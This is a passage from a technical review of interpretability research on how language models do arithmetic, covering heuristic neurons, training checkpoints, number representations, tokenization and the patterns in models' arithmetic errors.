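If an algorithm is any recipe that a machine can follow mechanically, the bag of heuristics is one, since it adds up scores and chooses the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues deny only that there is a single step-by-step procedure that works for every pair of operands. Baeumel's group doesn't claim that there is one either, but says that heuristics and compositional mechanisms need not exclude each other, and that the model is far more organised than earlier work suggested. Lindsey and colleagues call the parts of their two paths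 heuristics, although those parts act in three ordered stages. Only *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* credits the models with a named algorithm, a form of the Clock method.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. All these accounts describe many units working in parallel, with their outputs combined at the end, and none reports the model carrying a 1 from one column to the next. Someone who accepted all the experiments could use either label for addition and still expect the same results from them.

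The two accounts disagree partly about facts, most clearly about the tens digit. Baeumel et al. attribute it to a separate group of neurons, while in Claude it seems to follow from the estimated size of the answer and its last digit. In both Llama models, the tens group is the hardest to swap, which would fit the account of Claude. In OLMo 2, swapping the tens group works as well as swapping the others, and L22 N568 looks like a real tens neuron. Different models may compute the tens digit differently.

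A procedure for the last digit has to handle all 100 pairs of digits, while a collection of learned rules could miss some. None of these studies checked every pair. The swaps show that the groups can control a digit, but not that they compute it correctly for every pair.

One could test the tens and hundreds by comparing a neuron's activation on sums equal to 399 and to 400, which differ in all three digits but only by 1 in size. The activation should change sharply if the neuron follows the hundreds digit and barely change if it follows the size of the sum.

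## How the neurons form during training

Nearly all the experiments so far examine a fully trained model, so they can't show whether the heuristic neurons were there from early on or replaced an older way of doing arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues studied this in Pythia-6.9B, whose makers also published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They analysed the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, and earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered the model's arithmetic good enough to study.

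### Thirteen checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B

To find out when the heuristic neurons formed, Nikankin and colleagues checked whether each neuron with a heuristic label in the finished model, such as "result is even", had the same label at each earlier checkpoint. The share with matching labels grew gradually from an early checkpoint onwards.

That growth is weak evidence that the model was settling down. The share has to be 100% at the last checkpoint, which is compared with itself. Even if neurons had kept swapping roles at a constant rate throughout training, the checkpoint from step 133,000 would resemble the final model more than the one from step 23,000. Comparing each checkpoint with the next would be a better test, since fewer and fewer neurons should change labels if the model was settling down.

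The researchers next asked whether the model had other heuristic neurons earlier in training. They measured the faithfulness of each checkpoint's circuit twice, first with all the heuristic neurons it had at the time and then with only those that also belong to the final set. On average, the circuit with the smaller set was 79% as faithful as the one with the full set.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the other neurons mattered less and slowly fell out of use. This is plausible, but those neurons didn't necessarily contribute the missing 21%. Many neurons push towards the same answer, so the ones that later lost their labels might also have scored well by themselves. The published results don't include that test. The average also covers late checkpoints, where the two sets are almost the same, so the figure for early checkpoints is probably lower.

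The model might also have used a different mechanism first, with the heuristics taking over later. To test this, the researchers repeated the prompt-specific knockout at every checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. They removed 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fit the prompt. Removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at all 13 checkpoints, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a separate mechanism that could answer unaided should still have produced some correct answers. However, the test would not reveal an early mechanism that used the same neurons for its output. If the model had looked up "158" in a memorised table and the late neurons only turned it into token scores, removing them would have reduced accuracy just as much.

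Pythia is also a poor model for this purpose. Even at the end of training it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and the knockouts use only prompts that it answers correctly. Its 75% accuracy on division is not much better evidence. Half of all division prompts have the result 0. If Pythia answers all of these correctly, they make up two thirds of its correct divisions, and about 33 of the 50 division prompts in the knockouts would test little more than whether some neurons promote "0".

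The study also leaves out the first 23,000 steps, or 16% of training. The model is unlikely to have had a strong arithmetic mechanism that early, given how badly it did at arithmetic, but it could have memorised a few sums before it developed any heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and then overfit to them. Results from one weak model can't establish that, and a more accurate model such as Llama-3-8B may have developed differently.

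### Where the remainders come from

The checkpoints show roughly when the neurons acquired their labels, but not what in training led them to respond to remainders. A neuron can easily detect that a number ends in 8 only if the running state already separates such numbers from others. In *Convergent Evolution*, Deqing Fu and four co-authors trained small language models under controlled conditions to learn what produces representations that separate numbers this way.

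They used two measures. One is the strength of the waves in the number embeddings, at periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The other is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts a number's remainder from its embedding. They report it as Cohen's kappa, which for $T$ equally common remainders is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. With ten possible last digits, a kappa of 85.4% means the probe is right 86.9% of the time.

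Fu and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The same waves appear in older word vectors and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. The waves alone are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

Power at period 10 only measures how far apart the average representations of the ten last digits are. If a model placed the numbers from 0 to 999 on a straight line, those ending in 0 would average 495 and those ending in 9 would average 504, yet no cut in the line would separate the two groups. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe needs some power at a period to work, but that this power is never enough on its own. Their clearest real example is an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. It had more power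 at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but the probe did no better than chance. Probe accuracy is the more relevant measure for heuristic neurons, because a neuron's input weights read the model's state linearly, as the probe does.

In these experiments, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. To see which parts of the text matter, they removed one kind of information at a time and trained a new transformer on what was left.

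| Training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | Chance |

The waves looked nearly the same in all of these models, including the last one. The probe results show at least two sources of information contribute. A model that never sees two numbers together can learn about them only from the surrounding words, and it still reaches 45% on the probe. Replacing the numbers with runs from other documents breaks the link to the words but keeps realistic sequences of numbers, and the resulting model reaches 28.8%.

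The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, has a smaller effect. The transformer reached a kappa of 85.4% with the Muon optimizer and 72.1% with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW (80.1% against 76.7%). Architecture can matter much more. The LSTM seems to fail partly because it lacks residual connections, the additions that make up a transformer's running state. When Fu and colleagues added them, kappa rose from chance to 39%.

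Both measures increased smoothly during the transformer's training. This resembles the gradual growth of Pythia's heuristic neurons, but no one has tracked embeddings and neurons together in one model. Fu and colleagues also trained two of their models further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The one first trained on normal text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. That fits the idea that readable remainders help with arithmetic, but the second model would also have missed everything else that text can teach about numbers.

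The same probe suggests which modulo heuristics are plausible in Llama-3-8B. It recovers remainders modulo 2, 3, 5 and 10 from the model's embeddings almost perfectly, with a kappa of at least 99.8% for each. Kappa is 82.0% for 4 and 54.5% for 8, and the probe does little or no better than chance for 7 and 9. The result for 3 is surprising because Arora and colleagues searched a close relative of this model and found no neuron that tracks the remainder of a sum modulo 3. A model can evidently hold this information about each operand without any single neuron using it for the result. In DeepSeek-V3, remainders modulo 7 and 9 can also be recovered (84.4% and 92.0%), so the poor results for them in Llama do not reflect a general limit of language models.

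### Learning addition from nothing but sums

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers of the same size from random weights on sums alone, with two random seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the operands had up to nine digits. In the other, both operands and the result were at most 999, so each was a single token, as in most of the experiments with Llama-3-8B. Only about 500,000 such sums exist, and each appeared roughly 1,000 times in training.

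The models trained on long numbers all learned to add almost perfectly, and probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from their embeddings almost perfectly. With one-token numbers, the outcome depended on the random seed. One AdamW model suddenly began to solve unseen sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training, while the other never fully learned even its training sums. The probes on these models stayed near chance throughout training. A transformer can therefore learn to add three-digit numbers without clearly sorting its embeddings by last digit.

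Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the way the tokenizer splits long numbers. In 1,450 + 2,800, the last three digits form the tokens 450 and 800, which add up to 1,250. The model has to write 250 and pass on a carry. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the operands' tokens at one position and $\gamma_i$ for the carry (0 or 1), the output token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000.$$

Such sums wrap around at 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. One-token sums never wrap around, so the model has no particular need to represent remainders. Consistent with this, in an experiment on six-digit sums, the model learned the usual remainders with tokens of up to three digits but none with tokens of up to six digits.

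The remainders a model learns also depend on the number base. A model trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, so the periods found in language models seem to reflect decimal notation. A model trained in base 16 learned no remainders that the probe could read. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes while 16 is a power of 2, so a sum modulo 16 doesn't split into smaller independent sums. But the wraparound argument alone would predict periods of 2, 4 and 8 in base 16, so it can't be the whole explanation.

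These results suggest that Llama didn't learn its modulo heuristics from the small sums in its training text. Ordinary prose, or arithmetic with numbers too long for one token, is a more likely source. The evidence is indirect, because Fu and colleagues studied embeddings and did not look for heuristic neurons in the small models.

### One token per number or one per digit

Other language models split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The paper cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently led to better arithmetic, and evidence that splitting long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, as GPT-style tokenizers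 do, hurts accuracy. Such a tokenizer splits 1450 into 145 and 0, so its digits don't line up with those of 800 when the model adds the two.

When each number is a single token, the model can learn to map pairs of tokens directly to an answer, using a lookup table or many partial rules. It can use the digits of "226" only if it has learned during training to represent them.

With one token per digit, the model receives "226 + 68 =" as 2, 2, 6, + and so on, and predicts the digits of the answer, 2, 9 and 4, separately. Each column then has only 200 cases, the 100 pairs of digits with or without a carry. A model could learn all of them and apply them to numbers of any length, as in the school method.

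The school method of addition is difficult for a language model because the method starts at the right and the model writes from the left. In 226 + 68, the first digit stays 2 because the tens add up to 9 even with the carry from 6 + 8. In 236 + 68, the same carry brings the tens to 10, so the first digit becomes 3. The model has to account for the carry before it writes the first digit.

In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann tested how far ahead language models compute in arithmetic. They trained probes to read the three digits of a result from the model's internal states at the moment it produces the first one. In Llama-3, which writes all three digits as one token, every digit was readable. In Gemma and Mistral, which use one token per digit, only the first was readable with high accuracy. Accuracy for the last digit stayed below 24% in every layer,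 and the middle digit fell in between. The researchers conjecture that these models look one digit ahead to guess the carry and ignore the rest. If so, models with single-digit tokens don't learn the full school method either, at least for the first digit. The probes don't settle this, because a model could track whether there is a carry without representing the digit that comes with it.

*Modular Arithmetic*, which found digit groups in Gemma 2 9B, comes closest to a neuron-level study of such a model. Swapping the hundreds group between prompts raised the probability of the other prompt's first digit by about 87 to 92 percentage points. The paper calls this test somewhat trivial because the group is so large. It analyzes heuristics inside the digit groups only in Llama-3-8B.

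No study published up to October 2026 appears to have sorted the neurons of a single-digit model into heuristic types. If such a model also relies on a bag of heuristics, it should use different heuristics for different digits of the answer. Range neurons would be enough to choose the first digit of 294, since that digit depends only on the result being between 200 and 299. Neurons for the last digit would become useful two predictions later. The missing units group in Gemma fits this pattern, but it would also fit a model that works column by column. Distinguishing the two would require examining the neurons at all three predictions and checking whether those for the tens respond to the two digits in that column or to the size of the whole sum.

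## Which wrong answers the account explains

Llama-3-8B gets about 5% of the arithmetic prompts in these experiments wrong. If a bag of heuristics produces its correct answers, the same neurons should help explain its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible causes. Too few heuristic neurons might fit a prompt, or enough might fit but give the correct answer too little support. The second could happen if neurons don't fire on a prompt their label covers, or if their value vectors give the correct number a low score.

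"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" compares two random samples of prompts, 50 that the model solves and 50 that it fails. On average, more neurons had heuristics that matched the failed prompts than the solved ones, so a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the problem. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed prompts, and the paper concludes that this weaker support is the main reason for the mistakes.

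This evidence is thin because each group has only 50 prompts, so a slight difference between averages may be chance. The groups may also contain different operations. Judging by the model's accuracy on each operation, division accounts for more than half of the model's mistakes but under 40% of its correct answers. If the researchers drew from all four operations together, the failed group would contain many more divisions than the correct group. Division has its own labels and neurons, so this difference alone could shift both the neuron count and the total support.

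The measure also ignores competing answers. If the correct answer, "158", gets a total of 8 and "168" gets 7, the model is right. If "158" gets 10 and "168" gets 11, the model is wrong, even though the correct answer has more support than in the first case.

A lower total also doesn't show where the fault is. If attention delivered 58 instead of 68 to the last position, the late neurons would support 168, and "158" would get less support even though every neuron had worked properly. It would be more informative to work out which neurons favoured the model's wrong answer over the correct one, but the failure analysis doesn't report the wrong answers.

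### Errors to expect for 158

The invented four-neuron example suggests which mistakes to expect on "226 - 68 =" when some of the support for 158 is missing.

| Missing support | Numbers that tie with 158 | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Range 150 to 160 | 168, 178 | 10 or 20 |
| Both ranges | Every other number ending in 8 | Multiples of 10 |
| Last digit | 150, 152, 154, 156, 160 | Even, at most 8 |
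| Last digit and parity | Every other number from 150 to 160 | At most 8 |

When the evidence about size fails, the last digit should still be correct and the answer should be off by a multiple of ten. When the evidence about the last digit fails, the answer should stay close to the correct one, 158. If parity fails too, 157 and 159 are probably the most likely answers, because real size signals tend to be strongest near the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues produced the first kind of error in GPT-2 XL by removing the slow waves and the second by removing the fast waves.

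The account alone does not predict how often each kind of error should occur. In the example, 158 scores 0.7 above 168 and 1.5 above 157, so an error of ten is easier to cause than an error of one, but the weights are made up. A real prediction would need the measured contributions of the heuristic neurons to every candidate. Without them, the account can explain many mistakes after the fact, even an answer of 258, which neurons for numbers ending in 58 would promote. Only an answer such as 391, which is far from 158 and matches none of its digits by position, would be hard to explain.

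Column subtraction with a forgotten borrow would also produce some of these mistakes. In 226 − 68, forgetting the first borrow gives 168, and forgetting only the second gives 258. An error of exactly ten is therefore not evidence for heuristics by itself. But a forgotten borrow always makes the answer too high, and it can only happen in problems that require borrowing. Weak evidence about size should lead to errors in both directions, including on problems like 228 − 15 that require no borrowing. No one appears to have sorted Llama-3-8B's mistakes on two-number prompts by direction and by whether the problem requires borrowing.

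### Mistakes in a single digit

Llama-3-8B gets 97% of two-number sums right, so they give few mistakes to study. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Amit Levy and Mor Geva gave the same model 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834.

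GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed the same pattern, though it took sums of about 15 numbers to produce enough mistakes to study. Longer numbers also led to errors that were multiples of 100 and 1,000.

Levy and Geva explain this by the model's use of a separate circle for each decimal digit. Noise in one circle would change only that digit, whereas noise in a single number line would mostly give near misses such as 834. To test whether the model uses the circles, they gave it prompts like "375 + 0 =" and reversed one circle in its internal state for the first number, which should shift that digit by five and turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of its answers came close. A similar intervention on a single magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. Disturbing one operand digit can therefore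 make just one digit of the answer wrong, but the effect is usually less clean.

In a second task, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It failed on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If it compared only approximate sizes, it should have failed much more often on pairs like 121 and 123 than on pairs like 121 and 821.

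The sums also fit the bag of heuristics, because neurons for the last digit can keep working while range neurons fail to separate 833 from 823. The 80% figure doesn't distinguish between the explanations, since if every error were exactly 10 too high or too low, about 90% of the wrong answers would still differ from the correct one in just one digit. Answers near a multiple of 100 would be a better test. If the correct answer is 893, a small error on a digit circle, where 9 lies next to 0, could change the tens digit to 0 and give 803, while a size estimate that is slightly too high would give 903.

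An answer such as 633 instead of 833 is harder to explain by size. A range signal accurate enough to exclude most numbers should make 823 or 843 much more likely errors than 633. Neurons that respond to a result's last two digits, such as those for results ending in 64, could explain 633 if the range signal were very poor. It may well be poor when the model adds seven numbers, but researchers found the heuristic neurons using prompts with two operands, and nobody has checked whether the model uses them the same way on longer sums.

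### Parity in wrong products

For multiplication, the best record of mistakes comes from digit-by-digit models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. The prompt was just the problem and an equals sign, and the models had no room to write out steps. The table shows how often each model's answer was correct and how often a wrong tens digit still had the right parity (odd or even). A random wrong digit would have the right parity 44% of the time, because four of the nine other digits do.

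| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, too many for its 92.7% to be due to chance. The effect is smaller for the units digit, at 89.8% against a baseline of 79.1%, mainly because most products are even and the model favours even digits anyway.

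The parity of a tens digit is easier to compute than the digit itself. For two-digit numbers with digits $a, b$ and $c, d$, the tens digit of the product is the last digit of

$$ad + bc + \left\lfloor \frac{bd}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

The tens digit of $(10a + b)(10c + d)$ is the last digit of the sum of $ad$, $bc$ and the carry from $bd$. For 47 × 38, this sum is 32 + 21 + 5 = 58, so the tens digit of 1,786 is 8. The product $ad$ is even exactly when $a$ or $d$ is even, so a few simple rules give its parity for every pair of digits, but the carry from $bd$ depends on the exact digits. A model with good parity rules and poor multiplication tables would often choose a wrong digit of the right parity, much as 156 ties with 158 when only the last-digit neuron is missing.

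This is a bag of heuristics applied to one digit at a time, which differs slightly from the Llama-3-8B account, where the parity neurons respond to whether the whole result is even. Preserving the parity of the tens digit in a single-token answer would require neurons that respond to remainders modulo 20. The Qwen models write each digit as its own token, so neurons that promote even digits would be enough. Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers and left the search for such neurons to future work.

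The effect is missing in Llama and Gemma. Low accuracy is a doubtful explanation, though Bolton and colleagues suggest it as a possible one. Qwen3.5-2B gets only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still have the right parity. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference either, because Gemma, like Qwen, writes one digit at a time. The models may have learned different rules.

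The leading digits of long products go wrong in another way. Most of the wrong digits were off by one, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, although only the largest products have these columns, so the samples are small. Bolton and colleagues attribute these errors to carries, but a slightly inaccurate estimate of the product's size would also cause them. If the correct product is 70,200 and the estimate is 0.6% too low, the first digit becomes 6 instead of 7. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so its size estimates are usually close.

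### Carries in long sums

When a sum is too long for one token, the model has to allow for carries from digits it hasn't added yet. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how this fails in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

Their central quantity is the carry potential $\Phi$, which is the sum of everything to the right of a column as a fraction of that column's unit. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column has 23 + 92 + 36 = 151 to its right, so $\Phi$ is 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random noise and rounds down its estimate. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the carry is off by one with probability

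$$P = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. They estimate that $\sigma$ is about 0.05. With $\Phi$ = 1.01, the formula gives an error in 42% of cases. With $\Phi$ = 1.10, it gives 2.3%, and with 1.51 practically none. The observed errors follow this pattern, with peaks near whole numbers and few errors in between, and the curve explains 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

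They also checked which part of the calculation causes the errors. They trained one probe to read the column's own sum from the model's final state and another to read the carry potential, then computed the digit from these two values. The model got 86.3% of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when the true carry replaced the probe's, but only to 90.5% when the true column sum did. The model therefore handles the column sum well but is weaker on the carry.

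Pushing the final state towards the next higher or lower carry changed the digit, and a smaller push was enough when the state was already near a boundary. This is limited evidence for the account because the final state directly determines the output, so the digit will switch easily whenever two digits have similar logits, whatever the cause.

Range neurons estimate sizes, and the carry potential is a size. Soft-edged range neurons would give good estimates in the middle of a range and poor ones at its borders, which would produce this error pattern. This explanation is a guess, since Wen and colleagues used probes on the last layer and didn't trace the neurons. They expect the carry signals to be harder to disentangle in models that put several digits in one token.

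The pattern doesn't hold for multiplication. Bolton and colleagues fitted the same formula to Qwen3.5-2B's results on products of two-digit numbers, and it fit worse than a flat line. The carry potential reaches 17 for 99 × 99, and the carries come from several partial products at once. Products without carries were still easier for the model than the others.

### The middle digits of long products

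Long multiplication has been a standard example of what transformers can't learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got at most about 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. About 80% of the individual digits were correct, however. The model learned the first digit and the last two early, then the third from the end, but never mastered the four in between.

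Bai and colleagues explain this by the number of digit products that each digit depends on. With $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, the total in column $k$ is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

and the digit is the remainder of $\hat c_k$ modulo 10. The last digit depends on one product and the fourth from the end on ten. The model has to collect these from many positions, and ordinary training doesn't lead it to do so.

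The first digit is easy because the operands' leading digits determine it almost completely, although it depends on all 16 products and should be the hardest by this count alone. The order of learning therefore fits a combination of size and remainder. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, a rough estimate is enough for the first digit, and the operands' last digits are enough for the final 5. The fifth digit from the right would require either an estimate accurate to about one part in 4,000 or the remainder modulo 100,000. Simple patterns do not determine the middle digits, whether or not these small models contain anything like heuristic neurons.

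The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when the researchers first trained it with written intermediate steps and then gradually removed them, so the architecture can do the task. The network learned to store products of digit pairs at earlier positions and fetch them when needed. Another network reached 99% without written steps when the researchers added a training signal that rewarded it for tracking $\hat c_k$. In the network that learned from written steps, the ten digits form a prism with the even digits at one end and the odd ones at the other, so parity is the most prominent distinction in this network too.

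*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication needs information from distant places. If the digit products are arranged in a grid instead of a line, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the task. On this view, the difficulty comes from writing numbers as a sequence. Both explanations concern answers that span several tokens, so neither explains the products that Llama-3-8B gets wrong when the whole answer is one token.

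### Imprecise attention

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a rival explanation for errors in arithmetic, which they contrast with the idea that models match patterns instead of following algorithms. At each step of a long calculation, the model should attend to a few digits and ignore the rest. They argue that it never ignores the rest completely, and that these small errors add up over the length of the problem until the total passes a threshold and the model chooses a wrong token.

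They describe the error as a vector with $q$ independent, normally distributed components, whose spread grows in proportion to the length $c$. The probability that it stays below the threshold is then

$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac q2, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac q2\right)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. With $q = 2$ this simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The next table compares this formula, for $r$ = 0.0001, with a model in which every digit fails independently at a rate chosen to agree at length 100.

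| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. Assuming independent errors fitted the results badly, while the two-parameter formula fitted nearly all of them, including those for multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, but worked again when the prompt prescribed a step-by-step method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro otherwise switches between methods for different lengths, which is closer to a collection of heuristics than to one algorithm with noise.

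When asked to treat numbers as polynomials, with a power of $x$ marking each digit's place, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This is consistent with imprecise attention causing the errors, since labelled digits are easier to find, but the prompt also gave Flash a more explicit method, which may also have helped.

The two explanations mostly cover different mistakes. All three models could write out their reasoning before answering, so their errors arose over long texts. "226 - 68 =" has only four tokens, so errors have almost no room to accumulate. The formula also gives only the rate of errors, while the bag of heuristics mainly helps predict which wrong answers will occur.

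Attention could still be at fault in short prompts if the heads that copy the operands to the last position deliver them inaccurately. One could test this on a product that Llama-3-8B gets right in Python but wrong in symbols. If transplanting only these heads' output from the Python prompt into the symbolic one repaired the answer, the fault would lie in what they delivered; otherwise, the late neurons would be the likelier cause. The transplants by Naganna and colleagues can't settle this, because they copied late neurons that may already favour the right answer.

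To test whether attention or the heuristics cause the errors on longer problems, one could keep the sum the same and add unrelated numbers to the prompt. Accuracy should fall steadily as more numbers are added if attention is the problem, and hardly change if the heuristics are. Errors near carry boundaries don't distinguish between these explanations, because Wen and colleagues suggest that attention spread thinly over a long prompt causes part of the noise.

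### How well current models do without written steps

Most of the accuracy figures above come from small or old models, and the best current models are far more accurate. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no visible reasoning. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 98.5% of the products right. Bai and colleagues described GPT-4 as failing on this type of problem.

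Its score rose to 100% when the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer. This filler adds no information about the problem but gives the model more positions at which to compute. Many of the other models also improved, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus the most, but GLM-5 showed no significant gain. An account in which all the computation happens at the "=" sign can't explain these gains.

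The leading models of 2025 still made mistakes on long additions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others to add two numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

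It is also hard to ensure that a model answers without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested 14 proprietary models up to GPT-5.5 under this restriction, reports that some kept reasoning at length despite instructions. Where more than 5% of answers broke the rule, the researchers repeated the test with a fixed output format. For Claude Opus 4.7, this lowered the score on one benchmark and slightly raised it on two others, so scores depend partly on how testers enforce the restriction.
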